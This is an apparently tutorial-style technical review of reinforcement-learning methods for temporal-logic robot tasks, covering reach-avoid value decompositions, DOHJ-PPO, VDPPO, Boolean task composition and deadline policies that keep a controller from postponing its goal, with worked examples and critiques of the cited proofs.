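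In reach-reach, the policy steers toward the joint target until the best margin so far for one of the goals is at least the joint value of the current state. It then steers toward the goal with the lower best margin. The boat at A has $y=1$ and $z=-1$, so it leaves for B.

### Learning both parts at once

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues train on the simpler tasks and the combined task together in DOHJ-PPO, a variant of PPO, although a learner could also solve the simpler tasks first. PPO trains a critic and an actor, the network that chooses actions. DOHJ-PPO adds actors and critics for the simpler tasks, and computes the new target margin from the extra critics' current estimates. All critics learn from the discounted Bellman equations of the previous section. Because the actors choose actions partly at random during training, the equations average over those actions.

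The extra actors start their practice runs from states that the main actor has visited. Otherwise, an avoid policy might learn to circle in a safe corner far from the goal, and its critic would give poor estimates near the goal, where the combined task needs them. When Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues removed this feature, DOHJ-PPO did no better than standard baselines. So the theorems alone do not explain the method's success, which also depends on estimating the simpler values well at the states the main actor visits.

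The discounted avoid value brings its own error into the new target because, as the previous section showed, it can make a doomed state look safe if the crash is far enough away. With margins of 1 and −1 and a discount factor of 0.999, this first happens 693 steps before the crash. Training on the one-legged Hopper robot and the F-16 ended with that discount factor and collected 400 or 200 steps per simulator at a time, so the error should matter little there. The error would appear closer to the crash if the hazard's margins were only slightly negative.

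A small grid world shows how reach-always-avoid differs from reach-avoid. The agent drifts upwards one cell per step and can also move one cell to the left or right. An obstacle lies just above the target. From the centre of the target, the agent reaches the obstacle's lower edge in 10 steps but would need 25 to get clear of it. An agent trained on reach-avoid can therefore reach the target safely and then crash. The agent trained on reach-always-avoid reached the target only where it could still avoid the obstacle afterwards.

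### Tests on simulated robots

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues then tested DOHJ-PPO on eight tasks in four simulated environments:

| Robot | Reach-always-avoid | Reach-reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | pass under a ceiling and reach a point without diving or falling | reach two points, which requires hopping forwards and backwards |
| F-16 | fly through a slice of airspace, then avoid the wall beyond it | reach a high target and a low one |
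| Wheeled robot (SafetyGym) | reach the centre of an arena with eight scattered obstacles | reach two opposite corners |
| HalfCheetah | jump over one obstacle to reach a point, without then hitting the next | reach a point far ahead and another far behind |

They compared it with ten other methods. Four turn part of the task into a constraint or penalty, and three use reachability but handle only reach or reach-avoid tasks. The other three are a multi-objective version of PPO, a version with a sparse STL reward, and a "decomposed STL" version.

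For reach-reach, the decomposed baseline learns the two reach values separately and goes first to the goal with the lower value. This can choose the wrong order, because a reach value measures how far inside the goal the agent can get, regardless of how soon it must go there. If island B were smaller than A and had a best margin of 0.5, the rule would send the boat to B first, and it could not come back. For reach-always-avoid, the corresponding baseline is the ordinary reach-avoid solution.

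Each trained controller made 1,000 runs from new random starting states. A run was a success if it achieved both objectives and a partial success if it achieved at least one.

| Measure | DOHJ-PPO | The ten baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Both objectives | first or second place in all eight tasks | few succeed as the dynamics get harder |
| At least one objective | high | high for almost all |
| Steps until success | consistently among the fewest | often more, especially on harder tasks |

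*Dual-Objective RL with Novel HJB Forms*, the project's web page (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), reports that DOHJ-PPO was the only method to excel at both kinds of task. Its advantage was largest on the HalfCheetah. A separate reach-reach test used the same robot with and without noise. Without noise, DOHJ-PPO's peak success rate was more than 30% above the best baseline's, based on the best of three training runs for each method.

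We would expect this gap between partial and full success from the inequality, since each objective can be achieved alone and the hard part is finding one run that achieves both. But partial success is a weak test in the reach-always-avoid tasks, where a wheeled robot partially succeeds if it starts in a safe place and never moves.

For reach-reach, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues tried three versions of the objective for constrained PPO (CPPO), the main baseline. The most faithful version rewarded the smaller of the two running best margins at every step, with success on both goals as a constraint, and it did by far the worst. The best version used the sum of the two running best margins in both the reward and the constraint, although a sum lets one goal make up for the other. The smaller of two margins can thus be the right definition of success and still be a poor reward. DOHJ-PPO keeps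 this definition but gives the learner separate estimates for each part.

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues write that their method needs little or no tuning. They changed the learning rate, the amount of random exploration and the final discount factor between environments, but did not have to choose weights to balance the objectives. The method needs more simulation because the extra actors need their own practice runs. The baselines also don't include a reward machine, which could record that the first goal was reached and would be a natural comparison on reach-reach.

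### When composing learned values is exact

In *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) had already found a setting in which an agent can combine learned values by minimum and maximum without error. Each run ends as soon as the agent reaches a goal state, and rewards are not discounted. All tasks share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, and differ only in the reward for ending at each goal.

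In this setting, "A and B" has a narrower meaning than in reach-reach. The agent must end in a single goal that satisfies both tasks. It cannot visit two goals in turn, because reaching the first ends the run.

Even here, taking the smaller of two ordinary value functions gives the wrong answer. Suppose the reward is −0.1 for every step, 2 for reaching an accepted goal and −0.1 for reaching any other goal. Task 1 accepts goals X and C, and task 2 accepts Y and C. The agent is three steps from X, three from Y and ten from C.

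| Final goal | Cost of the way there | Task 1 | Task 2 | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Y | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best goal | | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Both ordinary values are 1.7, but the combined task is worth 1.0. Nangue Tasse and colleagues explain that an ordinary value function records only the best result. Here that result comes from the nearest accepted goal, so neither value contains any information about C.

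Their solution is to learn a separate value for each final goal, $Q(s,g,a)$, with a large penalty for ending anywhere other than $g$. The agent combines two tasks by taking the smaller value for each goal, and only then picks the best goal. Working along the rows of the table first and then down the columns gives the correct 1.0.

This is exact because the best way to a given goal is the same for every task. If it costs $c$ and the two tasks pay $r_1$ and $r_2$ at the end, then

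$$\min(r_1-c,\ r_2-c)=\min(r_1,r_2)-c.$$

Both values refer to the same run, so the conflict behind the inequality cannot arise. The agent computes "or" in the same way, using the maximum. If each goal earns one of two possible rewards, the agent can also compute "not" by adding the values for "every goal accepted" and "no goal accepted" and subtracting the value of the original task.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that the two-reward case is even simpler. For each goal, the value function of any task is a copy of one of two functions, the one for "every goal accepted" or the one for "no goal accepted". So the agent can learn only these two, work out which goals a new task accepts, and look up the matching values. To combine two tasks with "and", it takes the intersection of their sets of accepted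 goals. For 16 goals, this method needs two learned tasks instead of the original method's six. In their grid of rooms, it also reached the best policy with less training per value function.

Neither method remains exact when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one action leads to goal X or goal Y with equal probability, and another leads to X with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end. For the task "X or Y", the first action always succeeds. But an agent that scores each action by the larger of its chances of reaching X and reaching Y gives the first action 0.5 and the second 0.9, so it prefers the second. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every non-empty set of accepted goals has a different best action, and 16 goals form 65,535 such sets.

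In 2020 Nangue Tasse and colleagues wrote that violating their assumptions has minimal impact in practice, and reported composed policies that were optimal or very close to it. The later tests by Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof support this only for small amounts of randomness. They made the agent slip in a random direction with a probability between 0 and 0.5. On the grid with 16 goals, both methods stayed close to the best possible return when slips were rare. As slips became more common, both fell below it, and the original method fell further.

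## Building a graph of values for larger formulas

The theorems on reach-always-avoid and reach-reach each turn a combined task into simpler tasks with known Bellman equations. Sharpless, So and colleagues extend this idea to formulas with any number of goals, with safety conditions, and with goals that the agent must keep revisiting forever. They identify which operators let a value function pass through unchanged, then rewrite larger formulas so that only those operators appear where needed. The result is a graph in which each node is a value function with its own Bellman equation, and each edge points to a simpler value used in that equation. As in the previous section, they assume that each action has one outcome and the run never ends.

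### Four rules for passing a value through a formula

Write v[A] for a new predicate whose margin at state $s$ is $V(A)$, the best score for A attainable from $s$. It turns a whole subformula into a number attached to each state, much like the distance to a goal. The four rules give the cases in which we can replace A by v[A] without changing the value of the larger formula:

| Operator | Rule |
|---|---|
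| Right side of until | V(q U A) = V(q U v[A]) |
| Or | V(A ∨ B) = V(v[A] ∨ v[B]) |
| Next | V(X A) = V(X v[A]) |
| And, if actions can't affect r | V(r ∧ A) = V(r ∧ v[A]) |

A formula's value is the maximum of its score over the agent's actions, so each rule depends on whether that maximum can be swapped with the operator. "Or" is also a maximum, and two maxima can be taken in either order, so V(A or B) is the larger of V(A) and V(B). For "next", the first action determines the next state and the later actions maximize A from there, so V(X A) is the largest V(A) among the states the agent can reach in one step.

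The outermost operation in the score for until is a maximum over arrival steps, which can also be swapped with the maximum over actions. For a fixed arrival step, the run splits in two as in the proof for reach-always-avoid, and the best score the later actions can achieve for A is v[A] at the arrival state.

"And" takes a minimum, and the order of a minimum and a maximum generally can't be swapped. As before, it can be swapped when the agent's actions can't change one of the parts, such as a margin at the current step.

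Sharpless, So and colleagues state the until rule for any formula on the left side, which is too general. Their argument works only if the left side's score up to the arrival does not depend on later actions. For example, (G q) U (F r) requires the robot to stay safe forever and also reach its goal. Its value is −1 for the earlier robot, which can either stay where it is or cross a hazard to its goal. Replacing F r with v[F r] changes the value to 1, because v[F r] is already 1 at the start and the robot can stay there. So and colleagues allow only a left side without temporal operators, and the decompositions below all stay within that limit.

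The rules alone are enough for some useful formulas. "Eventually stay in q forever", written F G q, has the same value as F v[G q], so a learner can find the avoid value for q and then use it as the target margin of a reach task. For a robot that has to park, the first step finds the places where it can hold its position, and the second gets it to one of them.

Goals in a fixed order work the same way. The formula F(r1 ∧ F r2) is a reach task with target margin $\min(r_1, V(F\,r_2))$, so the learner solves the last goal first and works backwards. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) derives a similar backward method for systems with an opponent. That method allows the safety constraints to change after each goal, as long as they don't become stricter.

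### Several goals in any order

Suppose the task joins several untils by "and", possibly with a permanent safety condition:

$$p=(q_1\,\mathrm{U}\,r_1)\wedge\dots\wedge(q_N\,\mathrm{U}\,r_N)\wedge \mathrm{G}\,q.$$

The rule for "and" does not apply, because the agent's actions affect every part. But the earlier equivalence for two untils extends to any number of them. Let $p_{-i}$ be the formula that remains when we delete the until for goal $i$. Then

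$$p\equiv(q_1\wedge\dots\wedge q_N\wedge q)\ \mathrm{U}\ \big((r_1\wedge p_{-1})\vee\dots\vee(r_N\wedge p_{-N})\big).$$

The right-hand side splits the task by which goal comes first, as it does with two untils. Sharpless, So and colleagues prove the equivalence by induction, adding one until at a time.

Now the rules apply from the outside in. The until rule replaces the right side by its value, and the "or" rule splits that value into one part for each goal. The margin $r_i$ at the arrival step no longer depends on the agent's actions, so the "and" rule separates it from $p_{-i}$. The value of the whole formula is therefore the value of a single reach-avoid task, whose target margin is

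$$\tilde r(s)=\max_i\ \min\big(r_i(s),\,V(p_{-i})(s)\big)$$

and whose safety margin is the smallest of all the safety margins. In words, the agent must safely reach any one goal at a moment when the rest of the task is still attainable. With two goals and no safety conditions, this is the reach-reach theorem of Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues. With one goal and a permanent safety condition, it is their reach-always-avoid theorem.

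### Two goals and a wall

The formula F a ∧ F b ∧ G q requires the robot to visit goals A and B and never hit a wall. It needs four values:

- The avoid value is V(G q).
- "A only" is the value of F a ∧ G q, a reach-avoid task with target $\min(a, V(\mathrm{G}\,q))$.
- "B only" is the same with b in place of a.
- "Both" is a reach-avoid task with target $\max(\min(a, \text{B only}), \min(b, \text{A only}))$.

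Suppose a robot starts in a hall from which it can drive to dock A or dock B. It can wait anywhere. It can drive safely from dock A to dock B, but the only way out of dock B goes through the wall to dock A.

| Place | a | b | q | Avoid | A only | B only | Target for both | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dock A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
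| Dock B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wall | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The value of the combined task, "both", is 1 at dock A and −1 at dock B, because a robot that goes to B first can't reach A safely afterwards. From the hall, the robot therefore goes to A. After that it should follow "B only", whose value is 1 at both docks.

### How fast the graph grows

Each value in this graph corresponds to a set of goals the agent has yet to visit. Deleting A and then B leaves the same formula as deleting B and then A, so the graph needs one value for each set of goals rather than one for each order. N goals have $2^N$ subsets. The empty set gives the avoid value, and the other $2^N-1$ give reach-avoid values. If the formula has no permanent safety condition, nothing remains to be done once every goal has been visited, so the empty set needs no value and the total is $2^N-1$.

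Ten goals that can be reached in any order need 1,024 values, far fewer than the 3,628,800 possible orders, but twenty goals need more than a million. A fixed order needs far fewer values because the set of remaining goals can only shrink in one way. For 128 goals and a safety condition, the graph has 129 values if the order is fixed and about $3\times10^{38}$ if it isn't.

Sharpless, So and colleagues compare this growth to the travelling salesman problem. Automata grow in the same way because their memory must also record which goals have been visited. A designer could keep only part of the graph, for example by ruling out some orders in advance, but Sharpless, So and colleagues leave such approximations to future work.

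### Goals to revisit forever

A patrol robot has to keep returning to its goal. The formula G(q U r) requires q U r to hold at every step. If until also requires q to hold at the step when the robot reaches r, a robot that satisfies the formula is always safe and visits r infinitely often.

The outer "always" is a minimum over steps, so none of the four rules can remove it. But once the robot has made a visit, the task it still faces is the same as the one it started with:

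$$\mathrm{G}(q\,\mathrm{U}\,r)\equiv q\ \mathrm{U}\ \big(r\wedge \mathrm{X}\,\mathrm{G}(q\,\mathrm{U}\,r)\big).$$

The rules for until, "and" and "next" give the patrol's value $V$ as the value of a reach-avoid task with target margin $\min(r(s), M(s))$, where $M(s)$ is the largest $V$ among the states the robot can move to next. The robot has to reach its goal and be able to continue the patrol from there. The target margin therefore depends on $V$ itself, which is still unknown.

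With N recurring goals, the values form a loop. The first value measures how well the robot can reach goal 1 at a moment when the second value is high at the next step. The second does the same for goal 2 and the third value, and the last refers back to the first. This takes only N values, compared with about $2^N$ for visiting each goal once in any order. Recurring goals need fewer values because we can fix their order without lowering the best score. Any run that visits every goal infinitely often contains visits in whatever cyclic order we choose. A fixed order can make the robot's route longer, but the score does not measure the route's length.

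A formula can also combine one-off goals with recurring ones. The graph then ends in a loop instead of the avoid value.

### Why the patrol needs a new Bellman equation

The self-referring equation doesn't determine the patrol's value. Suppose the robot is in a place where it can stay forever, with both margins equal to 1. The equation there reduces to $V=\min(1,V)$, which holds for every number up to 1. For ordinary reach-avoid, the discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues removes this kind of ambiguity. With the patrol's target, it becomes

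$$V=(1-\gamma)\min(r,M,q)+\gamma\min\big(q,\ \max(\min(r,M),M)\big).$$

In the same place, this gives $V=(1-\gamma)V+\gamma V$, which again holds for every $V$ up to 1. Discounting made the earlier equations contractions because their first term contained only known margins. Here the first term also contains the unknown value, so two guesses that differ by D can still differ by D after an update.

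Sharpless, So and colleagues repair this with the reach-avoid-loop equation, which leaves the unknown value out of the first term:

$$V_i=(1-\gamma)\min(r_i,q)+\gamma\min\big(q,\ \max(\min(r_i,M_{i+1}),\,M_i)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the smallest of all the safety margins, and $M_i$ is the largest $V_i$ among the next states. The unknown values now appear only in the part multiplied by $\gamma$, so each update multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most $\gamma$. In the place where the robot can stay, the equation becomes $V=(1-\gamma)+\gamma V$, whose only solution is the correct value, 1.

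The same theorem also states that the solution approaches the correct value as $\gamma$ tends to 1. That part is false for some patrols. Consider a loop of three cells that the robot can only drive around in one direction. One cell is a dock with goal margin 1, the other two have goal margin −1, and all three are safe with margin 1. The robot returns to the dock every three steps forever, so the correct value is 1. But the equation reduces to

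$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,r(s)+\gamma V(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the next cell. This is a discounted average of the goal margins, and as $\gamma$ tends to 1 it tends to their plain average, −1/3. The same happens with more goals. For two docks on a one-way loop of eight cells, both values tend to −1/2.

At each step, the first term adds a small share of the current margin, which is negative away from the dock. If a task ends after a fixed number of steps, the total of these shares tends to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1. A patrol never ends, so the shares keep adding up. The proof in the February 2026 version by Sharpless, So and colleagues takes the limit for each value as if the next value in the loop did not depend on $\gamma$.

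A patrol may therefore be possible even when this equation gives a negative value. Smaller negative margins make the sign more reliable. With a margin of −0.1 instead of −1 away from the dock, the value in the three-cell loop tends to about 0.27. The equation may still produce a good patrol, since frequent visits to the goals raise the value. Sharpless, So and colleagues note that discounting favours shorter loops, which is why the path from the discounted solution differed from the exact one in their grid-world example.

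An exact method that needs no discount computes the value of visiting the goal at least once, then at least twice, and so on, using each result as part of the target for the next. These values never increase as the required number of visits rises. Sharpless, So and colleagues prove that they converge to the patrol's value if there are finitely many states or finitely many actions, and under some continuity conditions otherwise. In the three-cell loop, all of these values are 1. Each round requires solving a full reach task, so the researchers use the method only for small problems.

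### The arrival step matters again

The rewritings for several one-off goals and for a single recurring goal work whether or not "until" includes the arrival step. The loop for several recurring goals works only under the stricter convention, in which each safety condition must also hold on arrival.

Suppose safety condition 2 fails inside goal 2, for instance because that dock lies in a restricted area. Under the lenient until, the robot may still visit the dock, because the condition need not hold at the step when it arrives. Under the loop, the robot could not visit the dock on the way to goal 1, because every safety condition applies throughout.

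In the February version, Sharpless, So and colleagues give a loop that works for the lenient until. On the way to goal 1 and on arrival there, the loop replaces condition 2 with "condition 2 holds or the robot is at goal 2". A footnote in the final version has "and" where this formula needs "or". Taken literally, the footnote would require the robot to be at goal 2 the whole time it travels to goal 1.

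None of these formulas has time limits. For systems in continuous time, Hirsch and colleagues add deadlines with the generalized reach-avoid task. The system must either reach a target by the deadline or be in a given set at the deadline, and it must respect a constraint until it does one or the other. If a second task starts at the deadline, its value can serve as the margin for that set, so a value can pass through a fixed time much as it passes through "next".

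### Training every node at once

Sharpless, So and colleagues wrote a tool, valtr, that rearranges a formula into a suitable form and generates the graph's nodes. For small problems, dynamic programming can then solve for the values in order, starting with those that depend on no others. For larger problems, they introduce Value-Decomposition PPO (VDPPO).

VDPPO trains one critic and one actor for the whole graph. Both networks receive the robot's state and a list of zeros with a single 1 at the current node's position, so the actor can behave differently at "A only" and "B only". During training, the robot practises every node's task, and the algorithm updates each node with the matching equation: avoid, reach-avoid or reach-avoid-loop.

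The update for "both" uses the values of "A only" and "B only", which the critic is still learning. Like DOHJ-PPO, VDPPO uses the current estimates, which is called bootstrapping. Early in training these estimates are poor, so the target for "both" keeps changing, but training for each node can start before the simpler ones are finished.

But DOHJ-PPO had separate networks for each value, which takes more computation as the graph grows. Sharpless, So and colleagues found that sharing both the actor and the critic across values gave almost the same success rate as separate networks and made training nearly N times faster for N values. Sharing only the actor raised the success rate, while sharing only the critic lowered it. They expected sharing to work because many parts of a task resemble each other, such as two goals that differ only in position.

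The trained robot starts at the node for the whole formula and moves to a simpler node each time it satisfies the current one. In the warehouse with two docks, it follows "both" until it arrives at dock A, then "B only" until it arrives at dock B, and then the avoid policy. The current node records what the robot has done, like the memory state of an automaton. In a patrol, the robot keeps moving around the loop of nodes. So and colleagues prove separately that switching policies built from such a graph can be optimal.

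### Simulations

Sharpless, So and colleagues compared VDPPO with four other methods:

- LCRL adds the memory state of an automaton to the robot's state and learns with a version of PPO.
- TL-MPPI samples many action sequences, uses robustness to find a good trajectory, and has the robot follow it.
- PPO receives the robustness score as its reward.
- PPO-LSTM is PPO with a recurrent network, which can remember past states.

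They trained each method with three random seeds, tested it from 256 starting states, and measured the share of runs that satisfied a finite version of the formula. This test is weaker for recurring goals, because no finite run can show that a robot will keep returning forever.

The first tests used a simulated point that moves in a plane and must avoid buildings. Every method could reach a single goal. When the point had to reach several goals in any order, every method did worse as the number of goals grew, but VDPPO performed best throughout.

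The difference was largest for goals in a fixed order, where VDPPO reliably completed sequences of up to 128 goals. In the February version, which compared it only with LCRL and TL-MPPI, neither baseline succeeded in more than 40% of runs with five goals. Sharpless, So and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking chance of completing longer sequences by luck. If an untrained robot had a one in ten chance of reaching each next goal, it would complete five in a row once in 100,000 attempts. VDPPO avoids the problem because the robot also practises the later parts of the sequence as separate tasks.

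For such long sequences, the discounted value stays positive only if the discount factor is very close to 1. The earlier corridor formula, $2\gamma^K-1$, also gives the value at the start of a K-step route through many goals. If 128 goals are ten steps apart, this value is −0.44 at $\gamma=0.999$ and 0.76 at $\gamma=0.9999$. The robot can still succeed when the sign is wrong, as long as the values at its current node rank the actions correctly.

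The February version also has a test in which the number of robots grows with the number of goals. Only VDPPO solved the problem with five robots.

Three harder environments test the method on more complicated movements:

| Environment | State variables | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | 30 | two herders drive a group of "sheep" through a narrow gap and keep them in a target area |
| Delivery | 18 | two fast robots keep visiting changing targets and meeting a slow supply vehicle |
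| Manipulator | 39 | a robot arm puts a cube in a drawer and leaves the drawer closed |

VDPPO had the highest success rate in all three tasks, by a margin that Sharpless, So and colleagues call significant. The baselines were too cautious in the two team tasks. In the robot arm task, they did better on the early parts than on the later ones.

The comparison with LCRL is the most informative, because LCRL also keeps a record of its progress and uses the same PPO settings. Keeping such a record therefore can't alone explain VDPPO's advantage. But those settings may suit VDPPO better, and giving the learning methods equal numbers of updates does not guarantee equal amounts of simulated experience.

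The margins in these experiments were mostly yes-or-no values, so VDPPO did not rely on carefully designed distances. If the PPO baselines used the same margins, their robustness reward gave little partial credit to learn from. A stronger test would also compare VDPPO with a method that guides the robot from stage to stage, such as TGPO or the distance-based rewards for automata.

### Drones and a quadruped

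Sharpless, So and colleagues also ran VDPPO policies on real robots, using small Crazyflie drones and a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. In the herding trial, one drone and the Go2 had to move three other drones, the "sheep", through a narrow gap. The sheep followed a fixed rule that drives them away from nearby robots and obstacles. The formula was

$$F(r_0\wedge F\,r_1)\wedge F\,G\,r_h\wedge G\,\neg c.$$

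The herd must reach the area in front of the gap, later pass through the gap, and eventually stay in the target area $r_h$ forever, without any collisions. The herding drone and the slower Go2 learned a division of labour that nobody had programmed. The drone flew through the gap and collected the sheep while the Go2 waited on the other side. When the sheep came through, the Go2 moved out of their way, then shifted about to stop them from spreading out.

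In the delivery trial, two drones had to keep visiting their own targets and returning to the Go2 for supplies. Each target moved to a new random place after a visit. Obstacles confined the Go2 to the centre of the arena, where the drones were not allowed to fly, so the drones had to meet it at the edge of that area. The Go2 learned to move between the drones and wait near the one that would need it next. The formula has four recurring goals, a target and a meeting for each drone. It does not require a drone to resupply between deliveries, so a drone that made ten deliveries for every resupply would also satisfy it.

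The trials show that policies trained in simulation can control real robots with different speeds and abilities, despite the delays and tracking errors of real hardware. Sharpless, So and colleagues report that the delivery team worked without crashing, but they do not give the number of trials or a success rate, so we can't tell how reliable VDPPO is. They also tested no other method on the robots, so we don't know whether a baseline would have done worse.

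The robots also did not have to sense their surroundings. An external tracking system measured every robot's position, using a drone without propellers as the marker on the Go2. A laptop combined the positions, ran the policy and sent each robot a velocity command. The sheep were drones that followed a known rule, which makes them far more predictable than animals or people. The jumping delivery targets, however, made the task harder than the theory allows for, because the decomposition theorems assume that each action has only one outcome.

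## When the best-valued action postpones the task forever

Always taking the action with the highest Q value is optimal for a discounted sum of rewards, but for "eventually" and "until" over an endless run, this policy may put the task off forever, even when the Q values are exact. So and colleagues demonstrate this with a very small example, construct policies that avoid the problem, and then use the Q function to supervise other controllers.

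### A goal that is always one step away

The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1". Both actions are available in both states and always work. The task is to reach state 1 eventually. The goal margin is 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 0.

Whatever the agent does now, it can still go to state 1 at the next step, so every action has a Q value of 1. If an agent in state 0 breaks the tie by choosing "go to 0", it stays there and faces the same tie at the next step. If it always makes this choice, it never reaches the goal and scores −1, even though every action it took had the highest possible Q value.

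To see why a correct value function doesn't prevent this, follow the highest-valued actions for n steps. For a discounted sum of rewards,

$$V(s_0)=r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{n-1}+\gamma^n V(s_n).$$

The last term is what the agent has yet to earn. It shrinks to zero as n grows, so the rewards already earned must add up to the promised value. For an undiscounted reach task, the corresponding equation is

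$$V(s_0)=\max\big(r(s_0),\dots,r(s_{n-1}),\,V(s_n)\big).$$

Here the last term need not shrink. It can stay at 1 for every n while all the margins before it are −1.

"Always" with a simple predicate escapes the problem because its equation has a minimum:

$$V(s_0)=\min\big(q(s_0),\dots,q(s_{n-1}),\,V(s_n)\big).$$

A minimum is never larger than any of its terms, so every safety margin along the way is at least $V(s_0)$. The run therefore scores at least $V(s_0)$, the best attainable score, and ties between actions do not lower it. This guarantee does not hold for a patrol, G(q U r), because an agent can keep postponing its next visit.

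Researchers in game theory and control have long known of related problems. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) requires a rule for choosing actions to be "proper" as well as value-optimal. A proper rule ensures that the game eventually reaches either the target or a state where the player has already lost. In *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) call a policy "thrifty" if it never gives up any of the attainable probability of success, and "equalizing" if it achieves the probability it preserves. The policy of staying in state 0 is thrifty but not equalizing. They also prove that choosing the highest-valued actions is optimal if every policy reaches either the target or failure in finite time. The two-state example doesn't meet that condition because the agent can wait forever.

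Discounting the margins breaks the tie, since waiting one step lowers the attainable score from $\gamma$ to $\gamma^2$. But with $\gamma=0.999$, the two actions' values differ by only 0.1%, and a neural network's error could easily reverse their ranking.

### Finding a deadline and keeping to it

So and colleagues restore the pressure to act by giving the agent a deadline. For q U r, let $V_n(s)$ be the best score attainable from state s if the agent must arrive within n steps. These values follow from one another:

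$$V_0(s)=r(s),\qquad V_n(s)=\max\big(r(s),\ \min(q(s),\,\max_{s'}V_{n-1}(s'))\big),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states the agent can move to next. Suppose a robot is two steps from the edge of its goal, where the margin is 0.5, and four steps from the centre, where it is 1. Outside the goal the margin is −1, and the whole area is safe.

| Steps allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
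| Best score from the start | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The best score without a deadline is 1, and the robot needs at least four steps to secure it. A run's witness time, a term from So and colleagues, is the first moment at which the run secures its final score. The optimal witness time is the smallest witness time among the best runs, which here is 4.

The policy then works as follows:

1. Find the optimal witness time and set a timer to it.
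2. At each step, lower the timer by one and choose the action that leads to the highest value for the time remaining.
3. When the timer reaches zero, switch to the policy for the rest of the task.

If the robot waits at the start, it has three steps left and can score at most 0.5, but it can still score 1 by moving, so the two actions no longer tie. In the two-state example, the timer starts at 1. Staying in state 0 uses up the only step and scores −1, so the agent goes to state 1.

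The third step matters when the task continues after the arrival, as in "reach the first goal, then the second". The until rule from the previous section lets the agent treat the value of the remaining task as the target margin. The timer then determines when the agent should stop pursuing that target and start the remaining task.

The agent can tell when to switch without computing the witness time, as So and colleagues note. It compares the score it can secure by switching now with the best score it can secure by continuing, and switches as soon as continuing offers no improvement. It still needs the deadline, though, because this test alone doesn't guarantee that it ever switches. In state 0 of the example, the agent is right not to switch yet, but if it kept choosing "go to 0", it would never switch.

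Li, Gong and Herbert had warned in 2025 that a controller derived directly from a value function over unlimited time might not reach its target in finite time. They also proposed using values with deadlines, but chose the deadline differently. Their controller uses the shortest deadline that makes the task possible, so in the table it would aim for the edge of the goal at step 2, not the centre at step 4.

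Both methods need values for a series of deadlines, and the computation may stop before it has produced enough of them. In a one-dimensional test by Li, Gong and Herbert, a point near the edge of the safe region needed 50 time steps to reach its target. With a discount rate of 1, the values took 85 steps to settle, which was enough. With a rate of 100, they appeared to settle after 6 steps, so the controller had no values for the longer deadlines.

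The problem doesn't arise in the same form if the task has a deadline, as Hirsch and colleagues' tasks do, because waiting too long then lowers the value.

### Why the margins must take finitely many values

An earliest useful deadline may not exist. Suppose an endless corridor has a goal margin of 0 in its first cell, 1/2 in the second, 2/3 in the third, and so on. The robot can get arbitrarily close to a score of 1 but never reach it, so a later deadline always allows a better score.

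This can't happen under the earlier assumption of So and colleagues that margins take only finitely many values. Minimum and maximum only select from existing values, and "not" only changes their sign, so every best score is attained at some finite time. Yes-or-no margins satisfy the assumption even with infinitely many states. Without the assumption, the same approach gives policies that come within any chosen distance of the best score.

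### Keeping the history or a single bit

So and colleagues construct two versions of the policy for until. The first works out the deadline from the history of the run. The second uses only the current state and one bit that records whether the agent has switched to the rest of the task.

The two can behave differently because the current state doesn't show how well the run has gone so far. Suppose a robot starts at cell 0 and can move one cell to the right at each step.

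| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Goal margin | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The safety margin at the start limits the score to 2, which the robot can get by reaching cell 2. The version with the history switches to the next part of the task there. The one-bit version no longer has a record of the limit by the time it reaches cell 1. The best score then appears to be 3, so it continues to cell 4. Both runs score 2, but the second takes two extra steps before it starts the next part.

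The one-bit version still can't postpone the switch forever. After each step, either the best score from the current state rises or the number of steps needed to secure it falls. The score can rise only finitely many times because the margins take finitely many values.

Its actions are also easy to store. As a computer calculates the values for longer and longer deadlines, it can save each state's best action at the first deadline where that state's value reaches its final level.

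The definition of optimality that So and colleagues use is stricter than usual. A policy must achieve the best score still attainable after any history, including one in which another controller made poor choices. They state that both versions meet this standard but omit the proof for the one-bit version. With graded margins, the one-bit version can fail.

Suppose a robot must collect a part and then deliver it, and each depot and delivery point has a margin for how good it is. The robot stops at a depot with margin 1. It can still reach another depot and a delivery point that each have margin 2, so the one-bit version doesn't switch to delivery. Another controller then drives the robot down a side road. From there it can reach either a delivery point with margin 1, or a depot and then a delivery point that each have margin 0.5.

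The version with the history counts the earlier stop and delivers for a score of 1, while the one-bit version starts again at the poor depot and scores 0.5. If every margin is 1 or −1, this can't happen, because the first depot from which delivery is possible already gives the best attainable score.

### Which formulas have an optimal policy

The policy for until is part of a larger construction. In the table, q and r stand for conditions on a single state, and A and B stand for any formulas already in the class.

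| Formula | Policy |
|---|---|
| q | any action, since actions can't change the current state |
| q U A | meet the earliest useful deadline, then follow the policy for A |
| X A | take the best first action, then follow the policy for A |
| G q | take the action with the highest Q value |
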